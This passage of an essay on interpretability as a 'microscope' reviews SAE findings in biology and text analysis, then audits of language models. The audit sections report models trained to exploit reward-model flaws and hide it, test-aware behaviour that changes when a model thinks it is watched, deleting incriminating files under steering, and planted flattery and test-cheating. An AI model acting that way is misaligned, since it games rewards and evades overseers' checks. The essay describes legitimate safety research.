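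Whether the result holds up is much less certain. With only 25 people in the test, the 95% confidence interval for fragment length runs from 0.56 to 0.95, and the one for methylation from 0.29 to 0.79. The intervals overlap so much that the test can't show length is the better signal. Length might also predict the disease because of how researchers collected the data. Goodfire acknowledges this, and says that establishing a biological mechanism would take experiments it has not done. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* calls the result the first major finding in natural science from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained for many uses). It may have been the first, but calling it major is premature until results are in from the larger studies now under way.

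### Finding what biologists already knew

Circuit tracing in protein models has produced more detailed explanations but fewer new findings. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (Tsui, Talreja and colleagues, 2026) studies a small version of ESM2, a model that learns from amino acid sequences much as a language model learns from text. Its system, ProtoMech, uses relatives of SAEs called cross-layer transcoders. These predict each MLP block's output from sparse features in that layer and all earlier ones, rather than rebuilding one layer's activations, so researchers can follow a computation through the model.

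When the team replaced ESM2's MLP blocks with ProtoMech, the model kept about 89% of its original performance at recognising protein families and 82% at predicting the effects of mutations. Circuits that used less than 1% of the features kept 79% and 74%. The replacement was only partial, because the team left the outputs of the model's attention heads as they were. When the team also let ProtoMech's errors build up through the attention heads, performance fell substantially.

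The team could explain some of the features. One responds to HRD, a sequence of three amino acids in the working part of enzymes called protein kinases. Biologists already knew this sequence, and Tsui and colleagues describe their findings as known motifs. To interpret a feature, they compared the amino acids that activated it with the ten proteins in a reference database that activated it most, and looked for shared patterns. This method works best for patterns that biologists can already recognise.

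ProtoMech also tested whether its circuits were useful for designing proteins. The researchers turned up the features in a circuit and used the model to propose proteins with up to five mutations. These designs scored higher than those from a simpler layer-by-layer method in 71% of comparisons. But the scores came from another neural network, trained on existing laboratory data, with the same architecture as the one used to find the circuits. Both networks could share a mistake that would show up only when someone made the proteins and measured them.

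Rediscovering known facts may be a necessary stage, because nobody has a list of unknown facts to check results against. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) explicitly based the design of *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* on rediscovery. They trained an SAE on an image model's activations without labels, then used labelled pictures to see which familiar categories it had found. For 26% of the categories in a standard set of scenes, at least one SAE feature passed their threshold for a match. The figure was 8% for each of two older statistical methods and 3% for a third. The SAE was not best on every measure, but it clearly covered more categories.

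They also showed how to search a large dictionary without reading all of it. Some *Heliconius* butterflies mimic one another closely, and the team wanted features that would tell pairs of subspecies apart. They gave each feature a score:

selectivity = 2 × |p − ½|

Here p is the chance that the feature responds more strongly to a random picture of one subspecies than to one of the other, with ties counting as half. If neither subspecies tends to get the stronger response, p is ½ and the score is 0. If one subspecies always gets the stronger response, the score is 1. The highest-scoring features included traits that experts already use to identify the butterflies, although the method's only guidance was the subspecies labels.

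This eases one of the problems with long feature lists. Someone with a specific question can sort the features by relevance to that question and inspect the first few, even if the rest remain undescribed. The same ranking could reveal a trait that no expert has noticed, but Beattie and colleagues say such discoveries are still future work.

### Hypotheses from text

Social scientists have begun to use SAEs in a similar way. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes HypotheSAEs, a method Movva and colleagues introduced in 2025. Suppose a researcher has thousands of headlines and knows how many people clicked on each. An SAE converts a numerical summary of each headline into a small set of active features. A statistical model then picks the features that best predict clicks. For each chosen feature, a language model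 compares headlines that activate it strongly with headlines that don't activate it, and describes the difference as a hypothesis in ordinary language.

These hypotheses are easy to state, but the network supplies only the terms for describing headlines, and the information about what people click on comes from the researcher's own data. This falls short of extracting what a network has learned about the world, though it could still lead someone to a pattern they would not have thought to look for.

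The patterns also need testing. With thousands of features to choose from, some will predict clicks by luck, and others will predict them because they track something less interesting, such as the topic of the story. The 2026 paper addresses the second problem by letting researchers account for chosen background factors when they select features. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes both generating and testing large numbers of candidate concepts.

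### Why scientific models may suit the method better than chatbots

A chatbot learns mostly from human writing, so people have already put most of its concepts into words. Protein and DNA models learn from sequences that nobody wrote and that people can't read like ordinary text. Goodfire noted, in describing its work with the Mayo Clinic, that a genomics model works in the "language" of DNA and that its outputs aren't readable the way a chatbot's are. The company has also applied its methods to Evo 2, a genome model. If such a model has found a pattern that biologists don't know about, its internals may be one of the few places to look for it.

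Claims from these models are also easier to check. A feature in a chatbot might reflect a fact, a common mistake or the plot of a novel, since the training text contains all of them. But researchers can test a claim about a protein or a blood sample in a laboratory or on a new group of patients. Goodfire and Prima Mente had taken the first small step toward such testing with their 25 people.

But unfamiliar data also makes a discovery harder to recognise. Anyone can read the passages that activate an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and see why it responds, but only a specialist could tell whether a feature that responds to a stretch of amino acids represents a known motif, an artefact or something new, and even a specialist may not know. In AMIR Lab's *AI as Biology's Digital Microscope*, ProtoMech's developers concede that current biological knowledge limits what they can interpret.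 They suggest that some circuits may correspond to mechanisms that biologists have not yet characterised well.

Sharkey and colleagues note that few people in most fields can do this work, because it takes expertise in machine learning and interpretability and enough knowledge of the subject to recognise an important new pattern. The Alzheimer's work brought together an interpretability company and a company that models epigenetic data, and the chess study needed world champions. Sharkey and colleagues expect more people to be able to do this research as more of the work is automated. Automation will probably help most with sorting and testing candidates. A language model that learned its biology from published papers may be no better than a biologist at naming something that isn't in them.

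## Does interpretability at scale give people knowledge, or only audits?

Audits give people knowledge about a model, such as whether it has a hidden aim, whereas Microscope AI was meant to give them knowledge about the world. In 2019, Olah ranked auditing first and microscopes last, and most practical results since then have been in auditing. Even in auditing, researchers disagree about how much SAEs and similar tools add to simpler methods.

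### What auditors have found

The best-known experiment is a larger version of the auditing game that Olah's team played at OpenAI. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They first gave it invented documents describing 52 such flaws, such as a preference for answers that recommend films. They also trained it to conceal what it was doing. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, and between them used SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

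SAE features related to the flaws gave auditors something to search for in the training documents. But the documents described the flaws outright, so it's unclear from the game how much the SAEs added for someone who could already search the data.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a public copy of the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, failed to reveal the copy's objective. One SAE feature was active wherever the copy exploited a flaw, whether it was recommending a film or adding needless decimal places. In the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor reading its description might well have overlooked it. The team did not know whether the feature would have helped an auditor.

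Anthropic used similar tools on a commercial model before releasing it in 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes 100 invented scenarios in which the model could misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. The model never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of cases its output included a remark that the scenario looked like a test, so it might not behave as well in real use.

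The researchers tried to suppress this awareness by steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in the model's activations. They recorded the activations a₁ for a sentence about an AI undergoing testing and a₂ for a sentence about an AI having a conversation. The difference gave them a direction for "being tested". As the model worked through a scenario, they changed its activation h at every token:

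h′ = h − α(a₁ − a₂)

Here α sets the strength, which must be large enough to have an effect but small enough to keep the model coherent. The researchers tried four directions built from pairs of prompts like this, along with ten SAE features. Suppressing any of them made the model mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also led it to misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios, while the rest had no effect on its behaviour. Suppressing ten random SAE features at the same strength produced no misbehaviour.

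The 8% figure is not a reliable estimate of the model's true rate of misbehaviour. The directions may have encoded some of the model's ethics along with its awareness of testing, and steering may have damaged its reasoning. Anthropic could not fully rule out either explanation. The result also varied with the test, and misbehaviour stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the original scenarios without any steering, so the new model still looked better. The audit did show that the new model's perfect score depended partly on recognising the test, which is useful to know before a release.

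By late 2026 this kind of work had spread beyond Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would assess its models from within the company. One was Goodfire, whose researchers were to analyse the models' internals to monitor and debug training runs. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches.

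Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the help but thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. That is a reasonable complaint about Goodfire's independence, but the arrangement is also a sign of demand, since a developer with a practical problem wanted people who could look inside its models. Goodfire had done related work in September with the research institute Ai2, tracing a model's unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples and testing ways to fix it.

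### Do SAEs help, or would simpler methods do?

When Templeton and colleagues published their Claude results in May 2024, the researcher Stephen Casper objected that they had not shown SAEs doing any useful safety task better than existing methods. Casper had long criticised the field for avoiding practical tests.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported such a comparison by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts to recognize harmful requests to a chatbot, then tested them on unfamiliar prompts. These included new jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous prompt in capitals. The team expected SAEs to have an advantage here, because a detector that used only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

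Instead, a linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could separate even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's rebuilt activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, which suggests that the SAE lost relevant information.

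*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, testing SAEs under four more conditions: scarce examples, one class much rarer than the other, some wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAEs outperformed ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

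These experiments looked for a concept that someone had already named. An audit for hidden behaviour is a fairer test of SAEs, since the auditor doesn't know what to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any of them was right.

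The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only use ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58% by having a second language model write many fragments of text, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format. SAEs helped little on any type of target. Steering the target towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, because the steered models often produced false confessions of faults, which the agent then pursued.

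SAEs helped in some cases. One version was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 when SAE features about regulation prompted it to ask about the subject. Two of the black-box tools raised this to 15. Another version cheated on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. The SAE showed features for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap" and think it may narrow as agents improve. That is quite plausible, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025.

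Results on these benchmarks also depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. In AuditBench, models that learned a behaviour from documents describing it were much easier to audit than models that learned it from examples. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found similar complications in medical models with planted biases. An interpretability tool revealed less about gender bias in models that had kept more of their original quality as chatbots (a correlation of −0.40), and more about race bias in models that were more accurate at their medical task (0.49). Nobody knows which of these planted behaviours resembles a fault that arises in ordinary training.

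### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Drawing a general lesson from results like these, the Google DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had stopped aiming for a complete account of how networks work. It would instead choose problems that mattered for making advanced AI safe and use whatever method solved them, starting with the simplest.

Some of the reasons came from changes in AI. Models had begun to show worrying behaviour, such as recognising tests, so researchers could study it directly instead of preparing for it in toy systems. The existing tools also worked poorly on long chains of reasoning and on agents that take many steps. The team was also disappointed by its own and others' progress. It had spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately without knowing what a given improvement was good for, but had learned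 far more from trying to use them.

The team therefore wanted each project to have a "proxy task", a test on today's models that would show whether the work was making progress. Its leading example was the Sonnet 4.5 audit, where it noted that a direction from one pair of prompts had worked better than any SAE feature. The auditors could suppress Claude's recognition of a test without understanding in detail how that recognition works. This is encouraging for auditing but less so for Microscope AI, whose only purpose is to help people understand.

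Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argued that by understanding a model's mechanisms, researchers can distinguish between explanations that look alike from outside. For example, they might need to examine the internals of a well-meaning model and a scheming one to distinguish them if both passed the same tests. He also thought this understanding was more likely to carry over to future systems than methods tuned to present ones. He pointed to progress, particularly in training models whose circuits are simple enough to follow.

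Another objection is that a team trying to improve a task score will tend to choose whatever raises it, and may never learn why it works. Google DeepMind recognised this danger and gave the example of a lie detector that scores perfectly by catching only models that openly state their intention to lie. The company answered that a proxy task can itself test understanding. Marks's auditing game does this, and so does predicting how a model will react to a change in its prompt.

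This answer works better for audits than for microscopes. An auditing game needs a secret that its designers know, whereas a microscope is meant to find things nobody knows. The nearest equivalent for a microscope is to turn a discovery into a prediction about the world and test it on new data, as Goodfire and Prima Mente did with their Alzheimer's signal. Such tests are slow and expensive, so a team that wants quick feedback will probably choose something else.

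### Known and unknown concepts

DeepMind still considered SAEs a powerful way to find things that researchers weren't looking for, but a poor choice once someone knows what to study and can collect examples of it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) made this distinction their main argument in *Position*. SAEs did worse than other methods in experiments that started with a known concept, such as detecting whether a text mentioned a basketball player or making a model more flattering, but did well when the task was to discover concepts, such as what makes people click on headlines.

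Peng and colleagues also explain why an SAE's faults matter less in the second case. A detector that relies on an unreliable feature makes a mistake every time the feature fails. But a feature that suggests a hypothesis is needed only until a person has read its description. The researcher can then label the headlines directly and check whether the pattern holds without the SAE.

The Sonnet 4.5 audit fits this account quite well. Before any steering, the researchers compared SAE features at different stages of training and found that one for fake or suspicious content had become more active on the tests of misbehaviour. They did not have to name that concept in advance. Prompt pairs worked well for suppressing awareness of testing once the researchers had decided to look for it, but the SAE was better suited to finding what had changed.

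The distinction is not clear-cut, though. In DeepMind's study of harmful requests, SAEs had one success, revealing accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples. This is exactly the kind of discovery Peng and colleagues have in mind, but Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results on such problems with simple methods. And in AuditBench, where the agent did not know the hidden behaviour, clever prompting worked better than the SAE.

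Whether any of this supports Microscope AI depends on what "unknown" means. Peng and colleagues count a concept as unknown if the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer beforehand, even if everyone understands it. For instance, a researcher may be familiar with surprise but not know that surprising headlines get more clicks. Most of what SAEs have surfaced is unknown only in this modest sense. The original hope for Microscope AI included finding concepts that no human had, and a method that relies on a language model to describe each feature in ordinary words will probably describe those worst.

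Still, a new connection between familiar ideas is knowledge, and much of science consists of such connections. Peng and colleagues propose using SAEs where a model predicts something better than existing theories do, for example to find which symptoms in medical records predict how a patient will fare. Sharkey and colleagues argue similarly about systems that outperform human-designed tools. The argument supports using microscopes to generate hypotheses for scientists, but gives no reason to think they could replace agents.

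Goodfire's funding announcement, *Our Series B*, describes its tools as a way to shape models and as "microscopes" for the new knowledge that models learn. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* calls understanding a "huge reward" in itself, beyond auditing or modifying models. These are a company's hopes for its own product. Its work so far gives them some support, but the evidence for scientific use comes mainly from the small Alzheimer's study, while OpenAI has invited the company to work on debugging.

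### Why not just ask?

AI-written proofs are a much stronger alternative to microscope AI than they were in 2019. By late 2026, AI systems were solving major open problems in mathematics and giving people the proofs. A proof is an output, but people don't have to trust the system that wrote it, because a mathematician or a proof-checking program can verify every step. This removes much of the worry about manipulation that had counted against oracles.

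AI systems can also write scientific models that people can read, such as an equation or a short program that predicts the data. Scientists can test the program on new cases and change a line to see what happens. They don't have to work out what a direction in a network's activations means, which was the hard part even for the world champions who studied AlphaZero's concepts. An agent asked to find differences in patients' blood might also have proposed fragment length, without anyone examining the internals of Pleiades.

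Asking a model works less well when it can't report what it has learned. A protein model can't describe a pattern in words, and even a chatbot may not have access to its own methods. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out its last digit. When they asked Claude how it did this, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. Only inspection revealed the method Claude had learned in training but could not describe.

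A model might also withhold something or say something untrue. In one of the Sonnet 4.5 scenarios, the model declined to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the direction for being tested, it deleted them. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that its choice had been affected by a suspicion that it was being tested, which no transcript would have shown. Nobody can check a plan or a piece of advice the way they can check a proof, so even incomplete evidence about what influenced it could be valuable.

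Such evidence is hard to get. Outsiders usually can't see a leading model's weights, and anyone with access must train an SAE or build another tool, then find people who can interpret the results. The raw output is also noisy. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter their SAE tool's output in several stages before an agent could use it. Olah's doubt about whether microscopes could compete with agents applies here too.

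Charbel-Raphaël Segerie rejected Microscope AI, among other hopes for interpretability, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He thought that fully reverse-engineering a capable system was far out of reach, and that interpretability had mostly explained things researchers had already discovered by other means. The second objection is weaker now that fragment length has become at least a candidate signal for Alzheimer's. The first still applies to anyone who hopes to extract everything a model has learned. But a scientist with a narrow question may need only one good feature, and in fields where models can't explain what they have learned, scientists can't yet get the answer by asking the model.
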